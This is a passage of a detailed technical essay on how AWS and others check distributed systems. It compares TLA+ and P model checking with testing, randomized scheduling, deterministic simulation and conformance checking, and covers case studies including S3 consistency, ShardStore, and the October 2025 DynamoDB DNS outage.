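The fullest account of a project that used P concerns S3. For its first 14 years, S3 could in rare cases return an old version of an object after a customer had replaced it. *Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021), a post on All Things Distributed by Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, explains that S3 kept the information about each object in a cache spread across many machines, and a write could pass through one part of the cache while a read went through another. Old versions were acceptable for website images and backups, but customers who ran large analyses had to build extra systems to catch them, such as Netflix's s3mper.

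The S3 team wanted every read to reflect the latest write without giving up the speed of the cache. That required a cache-coherence protocol, like those used in multiprocessors. The team added a component called a *witness*, which receives a notice every time an object changes. When a read arrives, the cache uses the witness to check whether its copy is out of date. If the copy is current, the cache returns it. Otherwise it discards the copy and reads from permanent storage.

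The witness keeps only a little information, and only in memory, so it is fast and easy to replace. But it may lose its record of recent writes when it fails, and the design has to stay correct if it does. The lock with numbered writes had the same weakness, since storage could restart and lose the highest number. Simultaneous writes to one object add another danger, because a customer whose successive reads reach different copies could see the new value, then the old one, then the new one again.

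Vogels writes that at S3's scale, an event that occurs once in a billion requests happens several times a day. At the rate he gives for S3, tens of millions of requests a second, it would happen at least every minute or two.

The engineers specified all the core protocols of the new design in P. Brooker and Desai say that this eliminated several design bugs early and gave the team the confidence to include risky optimisations. The team also ran integration tests, wrote proofs of the coherence algorithm, and extended its model checking to executable code. AWS introduced strong consistency in December 2020.

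Together, the checks took more work than writing the new system. The two or three weeks that engineers needed for a first useful result in 2014 are therefore a poor guide to the work of checking a change this deep. Neither account gives the number of bugs or describes any of them, so readers cannot separate P's contribution from that of the proofs and tests.

### Use up to 2026

Brooker (2024), in *Fifteen Years of TLA+*, lists Aurora, DynamoDB, EBS and Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, among the AWS products whose teams still used TLA+. He also quotes an earlier AWS paper, on which he was the lead author, about a small database built for high reliability. The database's engineers had used TLA+ to understand, check and document their protocols, and thought the documentation was perhaps the most useful. This claim is more modest than the one in the 2015 article. On one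 slide, Brooker answers "I don't know" to the question of how to reach ordinary working engineers.

The DynamoDB specification seems to have stayed in use for years. Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) write in *Amazon DynamoDB*, which Rath co-wrote, that engineers add each new feature that affects the replication protocol to the specification and check it. They say this has caught subtle bugs before the code went into production, including bugs that could have led to lost or incorrect data. Markus quoted the passage on the TLA+ mailing list in *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, a discussion of a large AWS failure. Andrew (2025) replied there that he thought Amazon had largely moved from TLA+ to P, and noted that Ankush Desai, who had championed P, had recently left the company. Andrew was writing as an outsider, and Brooker's list from the year before suggests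 that Amazon uses both languages.

In its most recent statement on the subject, *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what’s next* (March 2026), AWS says that automated proofs run whenever engineers check in code to S3's index subsystem, which holds information about objects. The proofs verify that the code has not weakened S3's consistency. AWS says it uses the same approach for copying data between regions and for access policies.

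Running the checks with every change is an advance on the practice of 2014, when engineers specified a design and then had no way to tell whether the code matched it. But the statement comes from an anniversary post for customers, in which AWS doesn't name the tools, say which properties the proofs cover, or report how many faulty changes the checks have stopped.

The effort of learning to write specifications may matter less in future. Brooker and Desai expect AI assistants to help developers write them, and the P project now offers PeasyAI, which drafts P specifications from design documents. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* quotes AWS as saying that one of its scientists used a language model with Lean, a theorem prover, to prove Aurora's segment repair protocol correct. Lean checks every step of such a proof, so it catches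 any mistake the language model makes in the proof. No tool gives the same protection against a drafted specification that omits an event, such as an operator replacing a server.

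## Comparisons with testing and cheaper kinds of search

TLC found bugs that AWS's tests had missed, but better tests might have found them too. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* by Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014). The researchers randomly sampled 198 severe failures that users had reported since 2010 in five widely used open-source systems that store or process data on many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They read the logs, code and discussion for each failure and reproduced 73 of the failures by hand. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access to the system or lost their data.

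Most of the failures had simple triggers. Three machines or fewer were enough to reproduce 98 per cent of them, and two were enough for 84 per cent. Three events or fewer, such as a write, a restart or a change of settings, could trigger 90 per cent. In 74 per cent, the right events in the right order always caused the failure, whatever the timing inside the system. A unit test, a short program that runs one part of a system in a prepared situation, could reproduce 77 per cent.

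The figure for three machines also supports the small-scope hypothesis, which engineers rely on when they check small instances. However, the sample contains only failures that developers had confirmed and resolved. Failures that need many machines may be harder to explain and so less likely to be included.

### Errors in the code that handles errors

In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Many of the mistakes were crude. In 25 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code did nothing or only logged the error. In another 8 per cent, it shut down the whole cluster in response to far more kinds of error than the programmer intended. In 2 per cent, the programmer had left a note to finish the code later, and in one of these cases the unfinished code brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines.

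A further 23 per cent involved mistakes specific to the system, but any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed them. Simple tests or careful reading of the error-handling code could therefore have prevented 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures. Yuan and colleagues also wrote a small program, Aspirator, that searches code for the three crude patterns. It takes less than 15 seconds per system and would have caught a third of the catastrophic failures in the four systems written in Java. When they ran it on nine systems, it reported 121 new bugs, 379 doubtful pieces of code and 115 false alarms.

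A team that wants fewer outages should probably start with checks like these. They take far less effort than learning TLA+, and most of the bugs they catch are coding errors, which TLC would miss because a specification of the design doesn't contain the faulty code. Because most of these bugs are coding errors, the study provides little evidence about whether simple tests would have found the design bugs at AWS.

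The remaining 34 per cent of the catastrophic failures are closer to those design bugs, because the developers had not foreseen the situation. In one, a client computer with faulty memory read data from HDFS and wrongly identified nearly every block as corrupt. It reported this to HDFS, which accepted the reports without checking its own copies and marked good data as lost for everyone. Yuan and colleagues do not suggest a way to find such bugs. Model checking could have found this one, but only if an engineer had thought to include a client that sends false reports in the model.

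### Tests that developers wrote afterwards

The developers who reproduced these failures with unit tests already knew what had gone wrong. One case from HBase resembles the lock with a time limit, in that a machine goes on working after the system has replaced it. The master loses contact with a server, treats it as dead, and starts to recover the server's data from its log. The server comes back, begins a new log and accepts more writes. The master finishes with the old log and hands the data to another server, so the new writes disappear.

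In about a dozen lines, the developers' test starts three processes and forces these events to happen in this order. To write it before the failure, a tester would have had to think of the order, as with the lock. Order mattered in 88 per cent of the failures that needed more than one event, and many events had to affect a particular piece of data or machine.

Yuan and colleagues doubt that many of the remaining bugs would be found by more testing of the usual kind, or by model checkers that start a real system and inject errors as it runs. The five systems they studied had already been through unit tests, random error injection and automatic code analysis, and 38 per cent of the failures occur only in systems that have been running for a long time. They advise starting from each piece of error-handling code and working backwards to a test that reaches it.

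### The odds for a random scheduler

A random test doesn't have to reproduce a trace exactly to find a bug, because most of the steps can usually happen in other orders without affecting the bug. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) uses this observation to test programs with several threads (parts that run at the same time), with a guaranteed minimum chance of finding a bug.

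The *depth* of a bug is the smallest number of ordering constraints that are enough to trigger it, where each constraint requires one step to happen before another. In a test where the lock expires only once, the seven-step lock bug has a depth of two. A must check the lock before it expires, and B must write before A does. The lock's rules enforce the other orderings the bug needs.

Probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT) controls the order in which threads run. For a bug of depth *d*, each run goes as follows.

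1. PCT gives every thread a random priority.
2. It picks *d* − 1 random points in the run.
3. At each step it runs the thread with the highest priority among those that are not waiting for something. When the run reaches one of the chosen points, PCT moves the current thread to a low priority.

If a program has at most *n* threads and takes at most *k* steps, one run finds a bug of depth *d* with a probability of at least

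1 / (*n* × *k*^(*d* − 1)).

The factor *n* comes from the random priorities. The thread that has to act late gets the lowest priority with a chance of 1 in *n*, and that is enough to satisfy one constraint. Each further constraint may require a priority change at one particular step out of *k*. The lock has three threads (A, B and the timer) and seven steps, so the chance is at least 1 in 21.

Each run of a test with three threads and 1,000 steps has at least one chance in 3 × 1,000², or 3 million, of finding a bug of depth three. At 100 runs a second, one computer would take about eight hours to do 3 million runs, and about 25 hours to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the bug. That is modest given that the number of ways to schedule three threads for 1,000 steps has 478 digits. But each extra constraint multiplies the worst case by 1,000, so a bug of depth four would require 3 billion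 runs, which would take almost a year.

The number of steps in a trace is a poor guide to these odds. Suppose a bug appears only if one thread completes 35 steps before another thread takes its first. A scheduler that picks the next thread by coin toss at every step would produce this order only about once in 34 billion runs. But the bug has a depth of one, so with two threads PCT finds it in half of all runs, whenever the thread with 35 steps gets the higher priority.

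AWS hasn't published enough to work out the depth of its 35-step bug in DynamoDB, so we can't tell whether a random search would have been likely to find it. The guarantee also covers only the order of events, and assumes that the tester has already supplied a test with the events needed to trigger a bug.

### Six known bugs, a million runs each

Burckhardt and colleagues ran PCT on six programs with known bugs and compared it with two ordinary methods. Stress testing runs a program repeatedly under heavy load, and the other method inserts random pauses at points where threads coordinate. The table shows the share of a million runs that exposed each bug.

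| Program | Stress testing | Random pauses | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFT (scientific calculation) | 6% | 27% | 50% |
| LU (scientific calculation) | 7% | 39% | 50% |
| Barnes (scientific calculation) | 0.7% | 1% | 49% |
| Pbzip2 (file compression) | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Work-stealing queue | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Dryad (data processing) | 0 | 0 | 16% |

Stress testing missed three of the bugs in a million runs, but PCT found one of them in most runs and another in about one run in six. PCT's developers reported these results themselves, though they say they tuned the stress tests as well as they could and beat the rates that earlier researchers had published. So when engineers report that long tests missed a bug, the length of the tests matters less than how they chose the order of events.

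The same experiments include a small comparison of PCT with CHESS, a model checker that runs the real program instead of a specification. CHESS controls the scheduler and systematically tries the possible orders, starting with those in which it rarely interrupts a thread. It found the bug in the work-stealing queue after about 200 runs and the one in Dryad after about 1,000. PCT found them on its 6th and 35th runs.

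PCT's advantage is less clear than these numbers suggest, because each comes from a single random search. At the rates in the table, PCT would need an average of about 500 runs for the queue, more than CHESS did, and about six for Dryad, fewer than CHESS did. Burckhardt and colleagues couldn't run CHESS on the other four programs, so this comparison can't settle much. It does show that a random search can compete with a systematic one when the bug needs few constraints. If CHESS ever finishes, it has ruled out the bug for that test, while more runs of PCT only make a missed bug less likely.

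### A whole cluster in one process

Machines on a network are harder to control than threads in one program, so the developers of FoundationDB, a database used at Apple and Snowflake, built a simulator before they built the database. It runs the real database code for many machines inside a single process. The simulator supplies the network, the disks, the clock and the random numbers, so developers can replay any failure exactly. Engineers call this *deterministic simulation*.

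For each run, the simulator picks a random cluster size, random settings and a random mix of requests. It then crashes machines and whole data centres, cuts network connections and corrupts data that a disk had not finished writing. Developers also mark places in the code where the simulator may do something unusual but permitted, such as returning an error from an operation that nearly always succeeds. This makes rare events common, as eXplode did for failed memory allocations. When the simulated machines are idle, the clock jumps to the next event, so bugs that take a long time to develop appear sooner than they would on real machines.

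The simulator tests only a sample of the possible runs. Its developers don't say how many bugs it has found, but they report that Apple's CloudKit service ran the database for more than 500,000 disk-years without any data corruption. That record is impressive for a database that has never had a full formal check, but it is self-reported, and nobody ran a version without the simulator for comparison.

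The simulator also depends, as a specification does, on its developers' assumptions about the world outside the database. Several bugs got through because the operating system guaranteed less than the developers had assumed. They avoid outside software partly for this reason. They replaced ZooKeeper, a coordination service in which their fault tests had found two bugs, with their own code, which the simulator could run.

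AWS now uses deterministic simulation widely. According to Brooker and Desai, its engineers write tests for particular situations, such as one participant failing at a certain stage of a protocol. They specify which orders of events to test, and can extend the scheduler to try random orders or every order. Amazon also injects faults into running systems, and carried out 733 such experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024. Brooker and Desai don't say how many bugs either method found.

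They do describe how AWS tested its software fifteen years earlier, around the time Newcombe took up TLA+. The company relied mainly on unit tests, often with simple stand-ins for the rest of the system, and on limited testing after deployment. So their claim that TLA+ found bugs that testing would have missed is partly a comparison with methods that AWS has since improved. Rath's tests of DynamoDB on a simulated network were better than these methods. But nobody has reported running today's simulators on the designs of 2011 to 2014 to see which of the ten bugs they would catch.

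### Sixteen bugs in ShardStore

The most detailed account of lightweight methods at Amazon concerns ShardStore, the software that stores customers' data on S3's disks. It had more than 40,000 lines of code, and engineers changed it constantly. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) report that their checks kept 16 bugs out of production. Five affected ordinary operation, five affected recovery from crashes, and six involved events happening at the same time.

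For the first two groups, the engineers used *property-based testing*, in which a program generates random inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. They wrote a much simpler version of each component, about 1 per cent as long as the real code. Where ShardStore keeps an elaborate index on disk, for instance, the simple version keeps a plain table in memory. The test, a form of conformance checking, applies the same random sequence of reads, writes, restarts and clean-up tasks to both versions and reports a bug if their results differ. For crashes, the engineers extended the simple version to record which recent writes the system is allowed to lose.

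Random sequences are long and hard to read, so the tool removes steps as long as the failure still occurs. It reduced one sequence of 61 operations, including nine crashes, to six operations with one crash. TLC's breadth-first search produces a shortest trace automatically, but removing steps comes close with much less computation.

One of the crash bugs shows how complicated a bug random tests can find. ShardStore starts each piece of data with a two-byte marker and puts the same random identifier at both ends so that it can recognise a complete piece. The following steps triggered the bug.

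1. ShardStore writes a piece whose closing identifier runs over onto the next page of the disk.
2. A crash destroys the part on the next page.
3. After the restart, ShardStore writes a second piece at the start of that page, and reports it as safely stored.
4. By chance, the marker of the second piece is the same as the missing bytes of the identifier, so the first piece looks complete.
5. The clean-up task accepts the first piece, skips past the start of the second, and discards it.

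If two bytes are missing, a random identifier will match the marker about once in 65,536 times, and the bug also requires the piece to have a specific length. Bornholt and colleagues ran tens of millions of random sequences before each release, and a developer's tests found this bug before the developer submitted the code for review. It appears to be a design bug, because each part of the code did what its designers intended, so it counts against the AWS engineers' earlier claim that they knew of no other way to find such bugs.

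The team also tried a more exhaustive search for crash bugs. The normal tests pick at random whether each component's unsaved data reaches the disk before a crash. The exhaustive version tried every combination of disk blocks that a crash could leave behind. It was much slower and found no additional bugs, so the team doesn't use it by default. This is one of the few published cases in which the same engineers tried both a random and an exhaustive search on the same code. However, the comparison covers only the states left by a crash, and by then the team may already have used the random tests to find and fix the bugs that both searches could catch.

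Bornholt and colleagues checked concurrency with two tools that run the real code. Loom is a model checker that controls the order in which threads run. It tries every order for a small test, except some that differ only in steps that don't affect each other. Unlike TLC, tools of this kind don't record the states they have visited, because the full state of a running program is usually too large, so they have to run the program again for each order. A small test of all of ShardStore takes tens of thousands of steps and the largest takes over a million, far too many for Loom. For those tests the team wrote Shuttle, which picks orders at random with methods that include PCT.

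Loom found a bug in the interaction between two background tasks. One task wrote new index data to the disk, but before it recorded the location, the other task, which was looking for data that nothing referred to, discarded the new data. The first task then recorded a location that no longer held anything. The loss depends on only two ordering constraints, so a random scheduler such as Shuttle might also have found the bug, but Bornholt and colleagues don't report whether it did.

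The 16 bugs include two in the simple versions, which leaves 14 in ShardStore, but the count omits bugs that developers found on their own computers before submitting their code. The checks missed at least one bug, which a colleague found by reading the code. Every test had used such a large cache that the code that handles data missing from the cache hardly ever ran. When the engineers made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug too.

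Even this less demanding kind of search took a lot of work. Two specialists spent nine months full time setting up the checks, and a third joined them for three months, for a total of 21 person-months. By comparison, engineers needed two or three weeks to get a first useful result with TLA+. In return for the extra work, the team got checks of the code itself that run every time someone changes it. Engineers with no background in formal methods later took over most of the work.

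### What a fair comparison needs

A brief search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that applied model checking and testing to the same system with comparable effort, though some may exist. Three recent papers come close in different ways.

*Specula* (2026) describes an automated tool that derives specifications from a system's code and checks them. The tool found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 200 of them through model checking and the rest while analysing the code and writing the specification. Breadth-first search was enough for 187 of the 200. People already knew about 42 of the 249 but had not fixed them, so other methods had evidently found at least some of the same bugs. The total doesn't show how many of the other 207 a good simulator would have found with the same amount of computing.

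*SysPro* (2026) compares its tool with random tests, which ran the faulty programs together for two hours per bug. The tests reproduced none of the 19 bugs, while the tool reproduced 18. But the tool is not a model checker, and it starts with a written report of the bug it has to find.

*Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) measures a method that sends inputs to a system, builds a description of its behaviour from the responses, and model-checks each draft. On average, the method found a bug with 3.4 per cent of the inputs needed to complete the description before checking it. Because this compares two ways of using the same technique, it does not show how many inputs an ordinary test would have needed.

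A fair comparison needs the same bugs for both methods, equal engineering time, and testers who don't know the bugs in advance. A common set of bugs is the easiest to arrange. *Experimental Setup*, a web page describing a comparison of tools that control thread order, lists three systematic kinds of search and three others, including PCT. All six run on the same programs, drawn from real security flaws and from a collection of 52 bugs in earlier research. The researchers left out 11 of the collection's programs because their bugs appear in every run. Such collections still favour bugs that some tool or tester has already found, and contain few errors in the design of a whole distributed system.

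Comparing the methods over equal time is harder, because they need different kinds of work. Most of the effort in model checking goes into the specification, while in simulation it goes into the simulator, which a team can then use for years. A two-week trial would favour TLA+, but a two-year trial might favour the simulator. The trial would also have to count the time it takes to learn each method.

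The requirement that testers don't know the answer rules out much of the existing evidence on both sides, including Kahan's tester for dividers, Munteanu's first specification and the HBase unit test. A better trial would give two teams of similar experience the same design, code and number of weeks. The organisers would then pool the bugs both teams found and count how many each had missed.

They would also need to record when each team found each bug, because a simulator, unlike TLC, can't be used until there is code to run. If both teams found the same design bug, the team with TLC might have to change a few lines of a specification, while the team with the simulator might have to rewrite a finished component.

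## Failures in systems whose designs had been checked

Engineers new to TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that the code matches the checked design. Newcombe and colleagues write, "The answer is that we don't." In 2014 they knew of no tool that could compare code with a specification, or generate code from one, for systems as large and complex as Amazon's. They argue that checking the design still helps, because a coding mistake is extremely unlikely to correct a design mistake. A specification also helps engineers find invariants. Programmers can partly check these with assertions, which test whether a condition holds as the program runs, but each assertion covers only a small, local part of a system-wide invariant.

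Even when the code matches the design, a system can fail because its environment behaves in a way the specification leaves out, or because nobody specified a property that rules out the failure.

### Sixteen bugs around proved code

Some researchers have tried to close the gap by proving properties of the code itself. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers. The developers had relied mainly on machine-checked proofs, not model checking. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading the code, looking for bugs they knew from other systems, and running the servers on a network and file system that misbehaved in permitted ways.

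| Where the bugs were | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build program accepted any code if the prover crashed |
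| Distributed protocols | 0 | |

The researchers spent more than eight months searching for protocol errors, but the bugs they did find came mostly from assumptions that the surrounding code did not meet. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which does not prevent packets from being lost or duplicated. In one test, a client wrote "NA" under a key and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and wrote "Reply" under another key. The network then delivered the packet containing "NA" a second time and the server applied it again, so a third client saw "Reply" but not "Request".

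One of Verdi's bugs was in code generated from its proved part. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server called a function to list the missing entries, ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof covered the list that the function returns, but not the function's memory use.

The specification bugs did not cause wrong results, but they weakened what the proofs guaranteed. IronFleet's servers discarded duplicate requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the altered code still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of the property did not include discarding duplicates. Chapar's developers had also used model checking, on client programs. One of these programs contained an assertion that could never fail because it repeated the condition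 the program had just tested.

IronFleet's build program treated code as proved when the prover crashed, even if the code asserted something false, because it stopped reading the verifier's output before the crash message. The IronFleet package also contained mismatched libraries that made the prover crash, so a user could have run into both bugs at once.

For comparison, the researchers sampled 555 bugs reported within one year in four widely used or mature systems without such proofs. Twelve were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because these systems have far more features and users than research prototypes. Still, the proofs seem to have prevented a kind of error that experienced teams continue to make. However, protocol bugs were only about 2 per cent of the sample, while storage on single machines accounted for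 230 bugs and management tools for 160, so proving only the protocols correct would have left nearly all of these bugs in place.

The researchers also built tests for the parts around the proved code, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They built the tests after finding the bugs, so this figure doesn't predict how many the tests would catch in another system.

### The component without a specification

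DynamoDB's engineers had specified its core replication protocol in TLA+, but that protocol is only part of the service. On the night of 19 October 2025, customers in Amazon's US-EAST-1 region, in Northern Virginia, could not connect to DynamoDB. The fault was in the software that manages DynamoDB's records in DNS, the system that translates names into the numerical addresses that computers connect to.

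According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, this software has two parts. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic and each machine's share. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans to Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Two of these copies, here called A and B, caused the outage.

1. Enactor A picks up a plan and checks once that it is newer than the last plan applied. It then starts updating DynamoDB's endpoints, the names that customers' programs connect to, but has to retry several of them and falls far behind.
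2. The Planner meanwhile produces many newer plans.
3. Enactor B quickly applies one of the newest plans to every endpoint, then starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own.
4. Enactor A applies its old plan to the main regional endpoint and overwrites the newer one.
5. Enactor B's clean-up deletes A's plan because of its age, although the plan is now in use. All addresses for the endpoint disappear.
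6. No Enactor can apply a later plan, so engineers have to repair the records by hand.

Like client A in the lock example, Enactor A acted on a check that was no longer valid. The endpoint lost its addresses at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers restored them by 2:25 a.m. Other AWS services that depend on DynamoDB had problems until the following afternoon.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a conference talk, available as an automatic transcript (Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). The Enactors did use a lock, which was a DNS record containing the holder's name and an expiry time. Every update first deleted and re-created this record, in a transaction that failed if another Enactor had taken the lock. The lock worked as intended, but it only made the Enactors take turns. One Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row, waited after each attempt,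 and fell behind. The team had considered that an older plan might briefly replace a newer one, but not that the plan might be old enough for the clean-up to delete.

The talk also explains why the system could not repair itself. With every update, an Enactor had to set a second record to the previously active plan, so that operators could return to it. After the deletion there was no such plan, which the code couldn't handle, so every further update failed.

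Kleppmann's remedy for locks would also have prevented the fourth step. If the transaction that installs a plan had rejected any plan older than the current one, Enactor A's update would have failed, no matter how long ago A had done its own check. The designers would have needed an exception for operators who deliberately return to an older plan.

Howard said in the talk that nobody had specified this component before the outage, although his team had specifications for many other parts of DynamoDB. The outage is therefore not a case of model checking missing a bug. Felipe Oliveira Carvalho pointed out on the TLA+ mailing list that using TLA+ in DynamoDB doesn't mean checking everything with it. Someone would first have had to worry about races in a set of DNS records with little concurrent activity, and Carvalho thought that an engineer who did would not even have needed TLA+.

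A specification written at the start might not have helped either. After the outage, the team wrote one in TLA+ from old design documents and code comments, with the help of Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant. According to Kazuya's transcript, they used it to confirm that the original design was correct. The code had departed from the design in small details over time. The Surfing Complexity post *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) concludes that a check at design time would have missed the race because the race did not exist yet.

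That argument applies to a check made only once. When a new feature affects the replication protocol, the DynamoDB team adds it to the specification and checks it before release. The same practice might have exposed the race in the DNS software, but only if engineers had recognised that such small changes affected the protocol.

### Rebuilding the race from outside

Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, soon reproduced the race with Spin, another model checker, working only from AWS's summary. He modeled one Planner and two Enactors instead of three, and guessed how the clean-up decides which plans are old. One of his invariants was that the system must never delete the active plan. In a run with a closely related invariant, Spin stored about 23,000 states and reported a violation. In the sequence it found, the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and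 deletes plans 1 and 2. The slower one then applies plan 3, which is now the active plan, and the faster one deletes it when it resumes its clean-up. Younas fixed his model by making the critical statements execute as one indivisible step.

Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, built a TLA+ model based on Younas's. In it, an Enactor receives a plan, applies it and cleans up in three separate steps. Demirbas notes that splitting the work improves performance because slow updates don't hold up everything else. As he describes the steps, before applying a plan an Enactor checks only that nobody has deleted it, not that it is newer than the current one. His specification can therefore reach the same failure without the outdated check that AWS describes.

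Both reproductions need only two Enactors and a few plans, which supports the practice of checking small instances. But both men knew which bug they were looking for, an advantage Younas acknowledges. He had no access to AWS's internal design, so he also expects his version to differ from the real system. Howard's team had that access but still simplified its specification by using a fixed queue of plans, whereas the real Planner never stops producing them.

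*Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+* examines a 28-day outage at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that involved a program that assigns work and the programs that do it. It argues that a short description of everything a system may do helps engineers understand such incidents, because tools that run the real code can only sample its behaviour.

### Overload that breaks no property

Restoring DynamoDB's addresses didn't end the outage for EC2, the service that rents out computers. An EC2 management program holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes. Renewals depend on DynamoDB, so many leases had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the program tried to renew them all. There were so many that the attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". At 4:14 a.m. engineers began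 to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines running the program, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. all the leases were back.

Brooker and Desai describe *metastable* failures, in which an event pushes a system into a bad state that it can't leave without intervention, even after the event ends. They count these failures among the most important causes of cloud outages. AWS doesn't call EC2's collapse metastable, but it fits the description.

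A small example shows how a short pause can have this effect. A server can handle 1,000 requests a second, in order of arrival, and clients send it 800 new ones a second. A client that gets no answer within one second sends its request again, up to three attempts in total. The client ignores late answers to earlier attempts, but the server still has to process those attempts.

If the server pauses for one second, 800 requests pile up. It can answer these just within the time limit and, with capacity for 200 extra requests a second, it clears the backlog in four seconds. If it pauses for two seconds, clients start to retry, and 2,400 requests are waiting when it resumes. A new request then waits 2.4 seconds, so its client gives up on that attempt too. Every client now makes all three attempts, which raises the load to 2,400 requests a second. The queue grows by 1,400 a second, and no client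 gets an answer in time, even though the pause is over.

A modest drop in traffic doesn't help.

| New requests a second | Load when answers arrive in time | Load when every attempt times out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 300 | 300 | 900 |

At 500 new requests a second, a healthy server would be idle half the time, but the overloaded server's queue keeps growing. The queue shrinks only when new requests fall below about 333 a second.

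This server loses no data and eventually answers every request, so it satisfies both the safety property and the liveness property that Newcombe and colleagues gave as examples. An engineer could add a stricter safety property, such as an answer within one second, but Newcombe's team considered this unrealistic because Amazon's disks, operating systems and networks do not guarantee a maximum delay. A specification that allowed for such delays would violate the time limit whenever a disk was slow. AWS can accept short slow periods but not long, severe ones, and in 2014 its engineers knew of no feasible way to predict the severe ones with a specification.

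Whether an overload lasts depends on rates and durations, which TLC's search ignores. According to Brooker and Desai, AWS increasingly uses *discrete-event simulation*. The simulator keeps a list of future events, such as arrivals and timeouts, and moves from one to the next. Engineers can run it many times with random event times to estimate how often the system collapses and how far they must reduce the load before it recovers. AWS has built some of its own simulators and also runs simulations from existing TLA+ and P specifications. Adding probabilities to TLC can give the likely spread of response times, which engineers can compare with what the company has promised customers.

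Unlike a TLC search, a simulation gives estimates that are only as accurate as the rates engineers enter. Brooker and Desai say the tools are still at an early stage and the work is expensive and complex, and they report no outage that simulation prevented. After the October outage, AWS also announced new tests of how EC2's lease manager recovers.

### Comparing logs with the specification

In 2023 the P team at AWS built PObserve, a tool for conformance checking. Brooker and Desai explain that it takes detailed logs from a system running in tests or production and checks afterwards whether the P specification allows the recorded behaviour.

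A related method for TLA+ is called *trace validation*. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how programmers add logging statements to the code, and TLC then looks for a path through the specification's states that matches the log. Suppose the specification is the repaired lock design, in which storage rejects any write numbered lower than one it has already received, and a log contains these events.

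1. A acquires the lock with number 1.
2. B acquires the lock with number 2.
3. Storage accepts a write from B.
4. Storage accepts a write from A.

The log has no entry for the lock expiring between the first two events, but the checker can fill in this step because the specification allows it. The checker cannot match the last event to the specification, since the specified storage would reject A's write. The mismatch means that either the code or the specification is wrong.

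However, conformance checking can find a bug only if the log contains an event that reveals it. If A always writes promptly, every log matches the specification, even if the programmers forgot to make storage compare the numbers. Conformance checking can therefore miss bugs that depend on rare orders of events, which model checking was meant to catch. It is better at finding departures from the specification that appear in ordinary operation. The specification must also be strict enough, since one that allowed every possible step would match any log.

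Brooker and Desai believe that checking the running system makes specifications much more valuable, but don't say how many mismatches PObserve has found. Cheng and colleagues list MongoDB and Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework among the systems that engineers check with TLA+. They also report that researchers used specifications of the actual code of the ZooKeeper coordination service to find deep safety bugs and verify the repairs.

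Engineers can also replay a checker's traces on the real code, as a tool called SandTable does. For the lock, such a tool would delay A's write until B had written, then check whether storage rejected A's write. This forces a rare ordering, provided the tool can control the messages and timing. Newcombe and colleagues had seen research on using TLC to choose test cases for hardware and thought it promising, but had not tried the approach on software.

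### Specifications written by language models

All of these methods need a specification that is close to the code. Cheng and colleagues estimate that an expert needs months or years to write one for a real system. Their benchmark, SysMoBench, measures how well language models can write these specifications. It covers eleven systems, ranging from a simple operating system lock with 213 lines of source code to ZooKeeper's leader election with 5,360. The model receives the code and a list of the actions the specification must include.

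A program then grades the specification in stages. It checks the syntax, runs the specification in TLC, compares it with logs from the real system, and tests it against the benchmark's invariants. A specification with any syntax error does not proceed to the later stages. The researchers tried each method five times, kept the best result, and let the model correct its errors up to three times.

For the simple lock, all four language models wrote valid specifications that matched at least 80 per cent of the actions in the code. They did much worse on etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that servers use to agree on a sequence of operations. The table compares asking a model directly for a specification with having it translate the code statement by statement.

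| Method | Language model | Valid syntax | Runs without errors | Matches the logs | Invariants that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| Direct | GPT-5 | 48% | – | – | – |
| Direct | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | – | – | – |
| Direct | DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | – | – | – |
| Translation | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 67% | 15% | 92% |
| Translation | GPT-5 | 100% | 20% | – | – |
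| Translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | – | – | – |
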